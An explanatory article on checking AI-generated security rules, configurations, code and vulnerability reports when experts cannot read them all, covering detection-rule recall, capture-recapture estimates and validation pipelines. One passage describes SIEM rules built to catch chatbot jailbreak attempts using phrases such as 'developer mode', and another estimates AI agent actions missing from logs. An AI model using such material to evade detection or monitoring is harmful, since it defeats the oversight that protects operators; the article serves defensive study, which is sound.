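# Verifying AI-Generated Security Rules, Configurations and Code When Experts Cannot Read Them All

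## What has to be checked, and why people can no longer read it all

Verifying AI-generated security work means making sure that the rules, settings, code and reports AI models write to protect computer systems are correct before anyone relies on them. Security teams used to do this by having a second expert read each item, which worked while items took longer to write than to read. A language model now drafts in seconds what a specialist may need half an hour to judge, so teams have begun to replace this reading with automatic tests, mathematical proofs, reviews by other AI models, random sampling, and releases to a few machines at a time.

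A security artifact is any output that protects a system or changes its security. The main kinds are detection rules, configurations, code (including patches, which repair known flaws) and vulnerability reports, and what counts as correct differs for each.

### What the artifacts look like

A detection rule is a condition that a security system evaluates against logs, network traffic, files or email, raising an alert when it matches. Sigma is an open format for rules that search logs. This one matches when a Windows machine starts PowerShell, a scripting tool, with an encoded command, a common way of hiding what a script does:

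```yaml
title: PowerShell started with an encoded command
logsource:
  product: windows
  category: process_creation
detection:
  selection:
    Image|endswith: '\powershell.exe'
    CommandLine|contains: ' -EncodedCommand '
  condition: selection
```

Suricata and Snort inspect network traffic. The Suricata rule below raises an alert when a machine inside the network requests a web address containing a path that some malware uses:

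```
alert http $HOME_NET any -> $EXTERNAL_NET any (msg:"Malware check-in"; http.uri; content:"/gate.php"; sid:1000001;)
```

YARA rules look for patterns in files. This one matches a file that opens with the letters MZ, as Windows programs do, and contains a command for deleting files:

```
rule Self_Deleting_Program {
  strings:
    $mz = "MZ"
    $delete = "cmd.exe /c del"
  condition:
    $mz at 0 and $delete
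}
```

A correct rule matches the malicious behaviour in the forms attackers use, and matches little else. The Sigma rule above is valid, loads, and catches the textbook case, but PowerShell also accepts the abbreviations `-enc` and `-e`, and the rule misses attackers who type either one.

A configuration sets who may reach what. The fragment below, in the infrastructure language Terraform, opens port 22, which administrators use for remote login, to `0.0.0.0/0`, meaning every address on the internet:

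```
ingress {
  from_port   = 22
  to_port     = 22
  protocol    = "tcp"
  cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
}
```

An access configuration is correct if it allows the access the organisation intends and refuses the rest. Often nobody has written down what the organisation intends, so a reviewer has to already know, for example, that only the office network should connect to a given system.

For code, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, supply a good specimen. They gave AI coding agents programming tasks built from real vulnerabilities. One task called for a Java service that imports archives and parses each entry as YAML, a text format for structured data. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, parsed the entries as in the first line here; Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, from Anthropic and OpenAI, used the library's safe constructor, roughly as in the second:

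```java
new Yaml().load(text)
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text)
```

Both lines handle ordinary files the same way, but the first also lets whoever uploads the file choose which Java classes the server builds objects from, which can be enough to take over the server. Correct code therefore has to do what was requested without giving an attacker any way to misuse it. A patch has to fix the flaw it targets without breaking anything else.

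A vulnerability report on the same service might run:

> The archive import feature lets an attacker choose which objects the service creates. Any logged-in user can upload an archive, and the service parses each entry with `new Yaml().load(text)`. Uploading the attached archive reproduces the problem. Its single entry names a harmless test class, and the server log shows that class starting. The severity is critical.

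A vulnerability report is correct if the flaw exists, an attacker can reach it and its severity rating is justified. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, recommends that nobody start work on a finding until it comes with a minimal reproducer, a failing test, or an argument tracing a path from untrusted input to a sensitive action. Without one of these, an expert has to do the reporter's work to refute the report. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 to cut down on low-quality reports and the labour of checking them.

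### Counting mistakes

A false positive is an alert or finding about something harmless. A false negative is an attack or defect that a rule or check fails to flag. Suppose a company logs 100,000 events in a day, 50 of them part of an attack, and runs one detection rule over them:

| | Part of an attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| No alert | 10 | 99,890 | 99,900 |
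| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad, here 40/100, or 40%. Recall is the share of truly bad items that the rule flags, here 40/50, or 80%. Accuracy is useless here because a rule that never raised an alert would classify 99.95% of events correctly, compared with 99.93% for this rule.

Precision is much easier to measure than recall. An analyst can measure precision in a day by checking all 100 alerts, though at five minutes each, the 60 harmless ones take five hours. To measure recall, someone has to find the 10 missed events among the 99,900 that raised no alert.

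Precision and recall also apply to a check that examines artifacts. The check's precision is the share of the artifacts it flags that are defective, and its recall is the share of defective artifacts that it flags. The defect rate of a batch is the share of its artifacts that are wrong in a way that matters. An escaped defect is a defective artifact that passes every check and is released.

### Loud and silent failure

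People report a program that crashes, a rule that floods analysts with alerts, or a firewall setting that locks out the payroll office, because these failures inconvenience them. A silent false negative produces no signal, so it looks the same as having nothing to report. When the Sigma rule misses `-enc`, its owners see no alert, just as they would if there were no attack. The open port works for every administrator entitled to use it, so they have no reason to report it.

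After release, users complain about rules that raise too many false alarms and access settings that are too strict, so teams narrow the rules and loosen the settings. Hardly anyone complains about a rule that catches too little or a setting that allows too much access. If teams rely only on user feedback, their rules and settings will tend to drift towards errors that draw few complaints.

Ordinary testing, even when diligent, does not help much either. Kimi-K3 read eleven files for context before writing its 207-line import service. It also compiled the whole source tree and wrote its own test, which it extended from 27 checks to 33 after finding and fixing a fault with corrupt archives. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests that Wu and colleagues ran but failed all four security tests, so a user who accepted the code because it worked would have had no warning of its security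 flaws.

### How often generated code is insecure

Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code around each flaw at three scales, from single functions up to a large part of the project, and had six agents rewrite it from a specification that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and replayed an attack against it. Depending on the model, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of attempts that both worked and withstood the attack, at 25.1%.

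The agents did best on memory safety, where the defence is a check next to the code in question. Across the six agents, 34.3% of attempts in this category were both working and secure. On information exposure the figure was 0.7%, because the defence depends on knowing which data a response may reveal, and no specification stated that. Wu and colleagues retested four models with one added sentence requesting secure code. This raised the share of working and secure attempts by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four, but the best of them still reached only 46.2%.

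Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, reports better results on an easier test. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 short function-completion tasks in four languages, covering four weaknesses and scored by Veracode's own scanner. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the average model produced secure code on 56% of tasks, compared with 55% in the first report, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did so on 68%. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection (smuggling database commands into an input field) but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting (planting a script in a page that other people will open).

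Veracode chose tasks that a programmer can complete either securely or insecurely, and Wu and colleagues chose places where a vulnerability had already occurred. Most code is not written in such situations, so these results don't show that 44% of all AI-written code is vulnerable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 public GitHub files that showed signs of AI authorship. The scan found at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python. That is closer to an everyday defect rate for code, though a scanner misses whatever it has no pattern for. For code that handles untrusted input, the higher rates are the relevant ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the research, reports that in BaxBench, a test built on web application backends, attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly.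 None of these rates applies to detection rules or firewall settings, which go wrong in other ways.

### More output than anyone can read

If five experts can each do 20 careful reviews a day and a model produces 1,000 artifacts a day, the experts can review 100 of them, or 10%. If 5% of the artifacts are defective, a random sample of that size will contain about five of the day's 50 defective artifacts. The other 45 or so will be released unless something other than expert review stops them.

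If the five experts try to read everything with the same care, the backlog grows by 900 artifacts a day and reaches 18,000 after four working weeks. Clearing it would take them 180 working days, even if the model stopped producing more. To finish each day's output instead, each expert would have to review 200 artifacts, which would cut the time per artifact from 24 minutes to 2.4 in an eight-hour day without breaks. Keeping up with the same care would take 50 experts.

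Twenty reviews a day is also a high estimate. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, which at 24 minutes an item is 15 to 25 reviews a week. Five people working at that rate would cover about 2% of the model's output.

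The amount of code to check has grown fast. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, counted 275 million commits (saved changes to code) in a week, according to a statement Willison (2026) quoted in April. GitHub's *Octoverse* had counted nearly 1 billion in the whole of 2025. A commit can be a one-character fix, so the number of commits is a crude measure of how much there is to read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives a better one. Over a year, the lines of code in each change that people landed at Meta grew by 105.9%, and each developer produced 51% more changes a month. If both figures cover the same changes, there is about three times as much to read per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

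Vulnerability reports have also increased. The US National Vulnerability Database recorded 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July 2026, close to the total for all of 2025, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). Once a flaw is found, someone still has to confirm and fix it.

Some organisations have let the review queue grow. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares several hundred firms before and after they adopted AI agents and identifies code review as the bottleneck. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports that, in the paper's November version, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval by 56.1%. Reviewers spent longer on each change and commented more, and bug reports per developer did not rise significantly.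 This is the best evidence that human review still works when there is more code to read. But people file bug reports only about failures they notice, and Woodruff points out that the data include no production incidents. Hiring more reviewers is a slow remedy, because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code in question.

Elsewhere, reviewers are spending less time on each item. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that when code volume at Salesforce rose by about 30%, review time for the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. They took this as a sign that reviewers had stopped engaging with those pull requests. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% of developers said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted.

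Volunteers can also turn work away. At Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine, open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. The maintainers now limit most outside contributors to three open pull requests at a time (Lamb, 2026, *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*). A security team that needs rules for this week's attacks has less freedom to turn work away.

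### Four questions for any substitute

Whatever stands in for an expert on the unread 90% has to answer four questions.

1. What property does it establish? A syntax check on the Sigma rule establishes that the rule will load, which is some distance from establishing that it catches attackers.
2. What does it cost per item? The answer has to include the expert time that goes into its false positives. A check that takes a second but wrongly flags 200 of the 1,000 artifacts has used up the five experts for two days.
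3. What does it miss, and are those misses loud or silent?
4. Are its errors independent of the generator's?

The fourth is the easiest to overlook. Correlated errors are mistakes that the generator and checker tend to make on the same items. Suppose a model gets 10% of its rules wrong and a check misses a fifth of the bad ones. If the check is equally likely to miss any defect, 2% of all rules will be wrong and still pass. If the generator and checker share a blind spot, that figure can approach 10%. For example, a model that has not learned about `-enc` will leave it out of both the rule and the test it writes for the rule.

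The results of Wu and colleagues suggest how much models' failures can overlap. If the six models had failed independently at their measured rates, all six would have failed on at most 31% of the tasks, but they all failed on 56%. Using different models still helped, since at least one of the six secured 44% of the tasks, while the best single model secured 25.1%. Even so, in a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit sells AI review tools.

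## Detection rules that miss attacks without anyone noticing

To measure a detection rule's recall, a security team needs to know which attacks the rule missed, and a team that knew would already be writing rules to catch them. False positives are easier to count. *The State of Detection Engineering Report 2026*, a survey of 307 practitioners by SANS Institute and Anvilogic, found that 59% of teams track them.

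For most detection rules, recall (the share of attacks a rule catches) is unknown when they go live and remains unknown afterwards. Some missed attacks surface later, through a ransom note, a tip from the police or an investigation into something else, but these are a poor guide to the attacks that nobody discovers. Teams can stage simulated attacks, but these measure recall only for the techniques the teams think to stage. They can also read an elusion sample, which is a random draw from the events that raised no alert, but when attacks are rare the sample seldom contains one.

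### How a valid rule comes to miss attacks

Even a well-written rule cannot detect an attack if it doesn't receive the logs it needs. Teams run most log rules inside a SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers and searches logs from across an organisation. Elastic's *Is your SIEM actually ready?* gives the example of rules for CloudTrail, Amazon's record of activity in a cloud account. An organisation can switch these rules on without sending CloudTrail logs to its SIEM, and they will never fire. CardinalOps, which sells tools for auditing detection rules, examined more than 13,000 rules from hundreds of working SIEMs. On average, 13% could never trigger because of faults such as misconfigured data sources and missing log fields, according to BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025). Another vendor, Picus, simulated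 attacks on its customers and found that log collection problems accounted for 41% of rule failures, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*.

Logs may also arrive without the field a rule needs. The PowerShell rule shown earlier looks for `-EncodedCommand` in a field named `CommandLine`. Windows leaves the command line out of its own process-creation events unless an administrator turns on that setting. Elastic's standard log format names the field `process.command_line`, so the rule finds nothing there unless somebody translates it. An upgrade to log-shipping software can also rename a field and stop a working rule from matching. *ARuleCon* (2026), a study of automatic rule conversion, reports that teams moving rules between SIEMs face the same problem with string handling as well as field names.

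Whether anyone notices a missing field depends on how the rule uses it. If the rule needs the field in order to match, it stops producing alerts, which is easy to miss. If the rule uses the field only to exclude harmless cases, the exclusion usually stops working, and the rule produces so many false alerts that someone quickly fixes it.

A network rule can miss attacks because its first line names the wrong port. For example, a rule for remote logins on port 22 inspects nothing useful if the company runs its login service on port 2222. Three practitioners surveyed for *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) prefer to name exact ports where they can, and write `any` when users may have moved a service. Choosing between them requires knowing the particular network. In the main part of the study, ten experts assessed valid rules written by language models and found faulty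 logic in 12% of cases.

A rule can also miss an attack because it specifies the wrong traffic direction. In *RuleAutoPilot*, Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu (2026) had language models write Suricata rules from recordings of malware traffic, then tested each rule on the recording it was written from. When a rule failed to fire, the most common causes were the wrong direction and too exact a match on content.

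A rule that fires on the example it was written from may match only that example. Ficke, Schweitzer and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives*, ran Snort on labelled test traffic and investigated what it missed. Snort raised alerts on four of the 62 labelled instances of SQL injection, and those alerts were for unusually small packets, which gave an analyst no information about the attack. Snort had a rule for SQL injection, but it searched for the text `1=1`, which attackers insert into a database query because it is always true. An attacker could use `2=2` for the same purpose, and the rule would miss it. According to Snort's manual, rules should target the vulnerability rather than a particular exploit.

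Ficke and colleagues also replayed an attack on MS08-067, a well-known Windows flaw. Snort had several rules labelled for that flaw, but none fired. Suricata detected the attack with its default rules. Anyone who judged Snort's coverage by its rule labels would have counted this flaw as covered.

A good rule can also stop working over time. The earlier Suricata example matches the path `/gate.php`, so it misses the malware once its operators rename the page. If they encrypt the traffic, Suricata can no longer read the path. Emerging Threats Open, a free ruleset, published 13,645 rules over two years, and Rehman and colleagues found that 64% of them read unencrypted content. Attackers can also study public rules and design attacks that avoid them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reports that Uetz and colleagues did this for widely used SIEM rules and got past nearly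 half of them in a live company network.

Defenders also create blind spots. When a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst typically adds an exclusion, such as "ignore this if the backup program did it". Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of revisions to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of Sigma rules, and found that 1,642 added exclusions and 304 removed them. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. They argue that exclusions last because analysts review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing. Exclusions were no more likely to be temporary when a rule was the only one covering an attack technique.

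A program without special privileges could match 64.1% of the file paths in these exclusions by choosing the right filename. A rule that ignores `backup.exe`, for example, may miss an attacker's tool with that name. SigmaHQ is a shared collection and may differ from one company's private rules, but companies that download it also get exclusions for software they have never run.

### Sublime Security's rule-writing agent

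An AI agent that revises its own rules to remove false alarms can narrow them in this way before anyone has used them. Sublime Security, an email security company, has an agent called ADÉ (Autonomous Detection Engineer) that writes rules for spotting malicious email. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) compared ADÉ's rules with those of the company's human experts.

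ADÉ starts from one malicious email. It examines the headers, text, links, attachments and sender for features a rule could use, looks up how Sublime's existing rules handle similar threats, and drafts a rule. If a syntax checker rejects the draft, ADÉ tries again. It then checks that the rule catches the original email and runs it on past email. Subagents, AI agents with narrower jobs, check the results for correct catches and false alarms and assess how easy the rule is to evade. ADÉ revises the rule until the results are acceptable, then passes it to a reviewer for approval.

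For the test, Bertiger and colleagues removed one human-written rule at a time from ADÉ's knowledge base. They gave ADÉ a single email that the removed rule would have caught, chosen by an expert as representative, and had it write a rule of its own. They then ran the human rule and the agent's rule over about 45,000 emails that Sublime had received for analysis over 14 days, with expert labels to show which flagged emails were malicious. They published results for 11 pairs of rules, scored like this:

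Score = ½ × [ TP / (TP + FP) + unique TP / (TP + FP) ]

TP is the number of malicious emails a rule flagged, and FP is the number of harmless emails it flagged. Unique TP is the number of those malicious emails that no other rule in Sublime's main collection flagged. Half the score is precision, and the other half rewards a rule for catching malicious emails that the rest of the collection misses.

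Bertiger and colleagues deliberately left false negatives out of the formula, because they had not told ADÉ what its rules ought to catch, and because in security "we don't know what we don't know". Two of the 11 pairs show the effect of this omission. One covers fake voicemail emails, which try to steal passwords by telling people they have a recording to hear. The other covers business-email fraud in which replies go to a different address from the apparent sender's.

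| Attack | Author of rule | Emails flagged | Malicious | Harmless | Unique malicious | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake voicemail | Agent | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.917 |
| Fake voicemail | Human | 344 | 304 | 40 | 264 | 0.826 |
| Business email | Agent | 35 | 35 | 0 | 4 | 0.557 |
| Business email | Human | 1,558 | 1,557 | 1 | 793 | 0.754 |

On fake voicemails, the agent's rule has a precision of 1 (6/6) and a unique share of 0.833 (5/6), which average to 0.917. The human rule has a precision of 0.884 (304/344) and a unique share of 0.767 (264/344), which average to 0.826. The agent's rule scores higher even though it found only six of at least 304 malicious emails, or 2% at most. At five minutes an alert, an analyst would need a little over three hours to review the human rule's 40 false alarms, which most security teams would accept to catch 298 more malicious emails.

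The human rule scores higher on business email because other rules had already caught 31 of the agent rule's 35 emails. Both rules have almost perfect precision, and the human rule's 44-fold lead in catches does not affect the score. Both halves of the score are divided by the number of emails flagged, so a rule that caught a single malicious email would score a perfect 1 if it raised no false alarms and no other rule caught that email.

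The agent's rule scored higher than the human rule in five of the 11 pairs, but it caught fewer malicious emails in all five. It caught more in only one pair, on emails impersonating the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where it scored lower. In total, the agent's rules made 740 correct detections and raised 16 false alarms, while the human rules made 3,345 correct detections and raised 66 false alarms.

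Bertiger and colleagues also measured how easily an attacker could evade each rule, using only the rule's text. Exact matches on values such as domains and addresses counted as brittle, and signals such as a sender's reputation counted as robust. The two business-email rules scored almost the same, 66.6 and 66.4 on a scale where 100 is the most brittle. These scores did not reflect how many emails each rule caught, which was 35 for one and 1,557 for the other.

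Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "somewhat apples to oranges". ADÉ worked from one email, while the human rule writers worked from a large collection and aimed to catch a broad behaviour. The results are good evidence about rules written from a single example, but weak evidence about what the agent could do with fifty. The study also doesn't report how many emails both rules in a pair caught, so the human rule's 304 voicemail emails might include all six that the agent's rule caught, or the human rule might have missed most of those six.

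Sublime Security now lets customers activate rules without human review if their precision on past email clears a threshold, according to its product documentation, *ADÉ*. By default, the threshold is 99% and the email comes from the last 14 days. Judged by their precision in the study, the agent's voicemail rule, at 100%, would go live automatically, while the human-written rule, at 88%, would wait for a person to review it. The documentation warns that a small number of matches can inflate measured precision.

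Narrow rules do less harm in this product than in a shared collection, since each one only has to close a particular gap for one customer. But ADÉ writes a rule only after a person or another Sublime tool has identified a missed email, so misses that go unnoticed get no rule.

### Seventeen rules that all parsed

Templates, like language models, can produce valid rules that seldom fire. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, Maiorano (2026) generated Sigma rules from templates, without a language model. When a simulated attack gets past a system's defences, the program looks up the attack's category and fills in one of 23 templates. It produced 17 rules, all of which parsed and converted into the query languages of two SIEM products.

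Three of these rules look for attempts to manipulate an AI chatbot. Maiorano loaded them into a working SIEM and tested them on 100 harmful requests, 50 each from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench. At least one rule fired on 15 of the AdvBench requests (30%) and 7 of the HarmBench requests (14%).

An earlier version of the templates caught none of the 50 AdvBench requests. It relied on phrases from known tricks, such as "developer mode", while most AdvBench requests are for harmful things in plain words. Yet the rules from that version passed a test with a 100% detection rate, because Maiorano had built the log lines in the test from the keywords in the rules. Maiorano points out that such a test shows only that the testing program works.

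Maiorano then added words for harmful subjects and patterns that pair them with verbs. The new rules caught 30 of the 50 AdvBench requests when run in a simple text-matching program, but only 15 in the real SIEM. Maiorano attributes the drop to a workaround for pattern syntax that the SIEM's search engine rejected. The 14% on HarmBench is probably a better guide to unforeseen attacks, because Maiorano rewrote the templates in response to the AdvBench failure. However, HarmBench includes subjects the templates were never meant to cover.

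The same workaround also broke the eight rules for web attacks. When Maiorano ran them on 50 harmless web requests, they raised no alerts, for a false positive rate of zero. The broken rules would probably raise no alerts during an attack either.

### Estimating how many attacks were missed

Maiorano's test uses labelled hold-out data, meaning known attacks that the rule's author did not use, so recall can be measured by counting how many the rule catches. But 50 attacks is a small sample, and a result of 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 44%. More attacks would narrow the range, but the test would still cover only attacks that somebody had collected and labelled correctly. Ficke and colleagues used test traffic that includes a malicious PDF, which the traffic's creators describe in their own paper but failed to label as an attack, so a rule that caught it would have been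 counted as producing a false positive.

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, can estimate the number of attacks in live data without a complete set of labels. It needs two detection methods and the overlap between their catches. Suppose rule A catches 200 attacks, rule B catches 150, and 100 of these are the same attacks. B caught 100 of A's 200. If A's catches are a fair sample of all attacks, B's recall is about 50%, so its 150 catches are half the total and there were 300 attacks. As a formula:

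N = |A| × |B| / |A and B| = 200 × 150 / 100 = 300

Together the rules caught 200 + 150 − 100 = 250 different attacks, so about 50 of the estimated 300 escaped both. When the overlap is small, statisticians prefer Chapman's version of the estimate, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives a total of 299.5 attacks, and it still produces an answer when the overlap is zero.

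This formula needs the number of emails that both rules caught, which Bertiger and colleagues did not report. If the human voicemail rule caught all six of the emails that the agent's rule caught, N is 304 × 6 / 6 = 304, and the two rules missed nothing. If it caught three of the six, N is 608 and they missed about 300. If it caught one, N is 1,824 and they missed about 1,500.

This estimate assumes that an attack caught by A is no more likely than any other to be caught by B. Similar rules break that assumption. Suppose there were 300 attacks, and A and B again catch 200 and 150, but B shares so much of A's logic that they overlap on 140. The formula now gives 200 × 150 / 140, or about 214 attacks. The rules caught 210 between them, so they appear to have missed four, when they actually missed 90. B caught 70% of A's attacks but only 50% of all attacks, which makes the estimated total too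 small by a factor of 1.4. Two copies of one rule overlap completely, so the formula estimates that they missed no attacks.

A blind spot shared by both rules distorts the estimate just as much, without changing the overlap. If 200 attacks using the `-enc` abbreviation, which neither rule recognises, are added to the original example, the figures stay at 200, 150 and 100. The estimate is still 50 missed attacks, but the true number rises to 250. Two rules from the same model could easily share a gap like this. Rules that specialise in different attacks cause the opposite error, because their small overlap makes the estimate too high.

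Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a system where the true number of AI agent actions was known, though some had gone unrecorded. Theodoro repeatedly shut down the software that carried two activity logs, so that both lost records at the same time. The 95% interval estimated from those two logs alone contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro pooled the two logs into one list and compared it with a different kind of evidence, a record of what had changed in the system by the end, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. If those count as failures, the result no longer establishes the study's target success rate of 90%.

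The method could fail even with the third record. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose the kinds of action that the final record could not show. The share of intervals containing the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened, so a user would have seen no sign of the failure.

A security team can lower this risk by pairing sources that fail for different reasons, such as an email rule and reports from employees. Analysts have to remove false positives from both lists and then match the entries carefully, because counting two different attacks as one inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. Some dependence between the sources will usually remain, since both are more likely to catch an obvious attack. If the estimate is 50 missed attacks, the team should therefore plan for more.

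## Parsers, log replay and simulated attacks

Teams estimate missed attacks after a rule is in use. Before release, they can put each generated rule through a series of automatic checks, called gates, and it must pass each one before moving to the next. A full pipeline parses the rule, returns any errors to the model for repair, compares the rule with existing ones, runs it over past logs to count false alarms, and runs it against a simulated attack to see whether it fires.

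A real generated rule makes these steps easier to follow. Cai, Qiu and colleagues, in *From Texts to Rules*, describe SIGMERGE, a system that turns written reports of attacks into Sigma rules. In one report, intruders ran a PowerShell command that uninstalls part of Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software. SIGMERGE's rule, lightly simplified, looks like this:

```yaml
title: PowerShell uninstalls Windows Defender
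logsource:
  product: windows
  category: process_creation
detection:
  shell:
    Image|endswith:
      - '\powershell.exe'
      - '\pwsh.exe'
  action:
    CommandLine|contains:
      - 'Uninstall-WindowsFeature'
      - 'Remove-WindowsFeature'
  target:
    CommandLine|contains: 'Windows-Defender'
  condition: shell and action and target
```

The intruders used only `Uninstall-WindowsFeature`. SIGMERGE added `Remove-WindowsFeature`, another name for the same command.

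### From the parser to the simulated attack

A parser checks that the rule has the required parts, uses operators that exist, and refers only to blocks it defines. It would reject the rule if the model had written `CommandLine|contain`. But if the model had written `Defender-Windows` as the target, the rule would parse and never match anything, because a parser doesn't check the names of Windows features.

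When parsing fails, the pipeline sends the error message back to the model, which tries again. Di Filippo and colleagues measured how much this loop matters in their July 2026 study of Snort rules. They gave 27 open models, which anyone can download, descriptions of six network scenarios and the known vulnerabilities in each. The models wrote 2,871 candidates with the basic shape of a Snort rule, and the program allowed up to five corrections for each. Of these candidates, 1,863 (65%) compiled, some only after repair.

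In the scenario that Di Filippo and colleagues describe in most detail, 54.85% of the valid rules needed the repair loop, and the other scenarios gave similar results. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the best success rates, with 87% of its rules compiling across all scenarios, but only 22% of its rules in that first scenario were valid at the first attempt. Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer produced no valid rules. Supplying published exploit code raised the average share of valid rules from 67% to 75%, but it also made the input about eight times longer, which worsened the results of models that handle long inputs poorly.

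Repairing a rule can change what it detects. Suppose the condition in the Defender rule had been `shell and action and feature`, but no block was named `feature`. The model could fix the error by correcting the name or by deleting it. Both versions parse, but the version with the name deleted fires whenever anyone uses PowerShell to remove any Windows feature. The later gates therefore have to run on the repaired rule, even if an earlier draft has already passed them.

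The next gate checks for duplicates, because two rules for the same behaviour produce two alerts for an analyst to close. *RuleGenie* (Shukla, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) converts each rule into a list of numbers that represents its content, then finds the five existing rules whose numbers are closest to the new rule's. A language model compares the new rule with each of the five and recommends keeping the better rule, merging the two or keeping both, but a person makes the decision.

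Shukla and colleagues tested this on 2,347 Sigma rules (139 redundant) and 1,640 rules (58 redundant) for Splunk, a widely used SIEM with its own query language. With GPT-4o comparing the rules, recall was over 90% and precision was 65%. A smaller model that ran on the researchers' own hardware had recall over 80% and precision of 75%. At GPT-4o's rates, the system would flag roughly 190 of the Sigma rules, and about 67 of those would not be redundant. If a pipeline deleted flagged rules automatically, each of these mistakes could open a gap that nobody would notice. For example, two PowerShell rules that differ only in `-EncodedCommand` and `-enc` look like duplicates but catch different attackers.

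Microsoft describes a similar search, used to find gaps in coverage. It takes attack techniques from threat reports, finds the existing detections that resemble each one, and has a model label the technique "likely covered" or "likely gap". A wrong "likely covered" is more dangerous than a wrong "likely gap", because it discourages people from writing the missing rule. Snort's rules for the Windows flaw MS08-067 never fired, so their labels could mislead a team into thinking the flaw was covered.

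In log replay, the next step, the pipeline runs the rule over past activity, as Sublime's agent does with past email, and counts the matches. If the Defender rule matches 12 events in 30 days of logs, and an analyst finds that all 12 came from administrators setting up servers, the team can expect about 12 false alarms a month. A pipeline could save the analyst's time by assuming the past month contained no attacks and counting every match as a false alarm. If that assumption is wrong, the team may reject or narrow a rule because it caught a real intruder.

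Finding no matches in 30 days of logs also limits how often the rule is likely to raise false alarms. If alerts arrive independently at a rate of r a day, the chance of seeing none in 30 days is e^(−30r), which is 5% when r is 0.1. The team can be 95% confident that the rule will raise no more than about one alert every ten days, provided that future activity resembles the past month's. A yearly maintenance job could still set it off. The misspelt rule that looks for `Defender-Windows` would also match nothing and pass this test, as Maiorano's broken web rules did.

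Only the last gate tests whether the rule detects anything. For this, many teams use Atomic Red Team, an open library of small scripted attacks. Each script carries out one technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. *Building Scalable Detection-as-Code Pipelines with Agentic Validation and Refinement* (Opel, 2025) proposes a pipeline for the SANS Institute that uses Atomic Red Team to test rules. Language models convert the rule's logic and analyse variants of the attack, Atomic Red Team runs the attacks, and Splunk runs the queries, so the pipeline can count both detections and misses.

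For the Defender rule, the pipeline would start a virtual machine, run the uninstall command, wait for the logs to arrive and check for an alert. An alert means that the machine recorded the command, the log reached the SIEM with the expected field names, and the rule matched it. The earlier gates confirm none of this. But the test covers only one command. The rule would miss an attacker who removed Defender with `reg.exe`, which edits Windows settings, or with PowerShell's `Remove-Item` command, two alternatives that Cai and colleagues note.

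A rule can also pass for the wrong reason, by matching something found only in the test, such as the name of the folder where Atomic Red Team keeps its files. This is more likely if the model sees the test's logs and can revise the rule until it fires.

### What experts made of rules that compiled

Di Filippo and colleagues asked ten intrusion detection experts to assess rules that had passed the first gate. All the rules came from DeepSeek-R1 70B, which the researchers ranked best overall, and they had already filtered out hallucinations and bad explanations. With each rule, the experts saw the network's layout, its known vulnerabilities and any published exploit code.

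They judged only 37.5% of the rules favourably, which would be 15 approvals out of 40 if all ten people assessed four rules each. Their confidence in the rules they approved averaged 3 out of 5. They rated the effort of repairing the rejected rules at 4.25 out of 5, and one wrote that an engineer would have to research the vulnerability "from the ground up" before starting.

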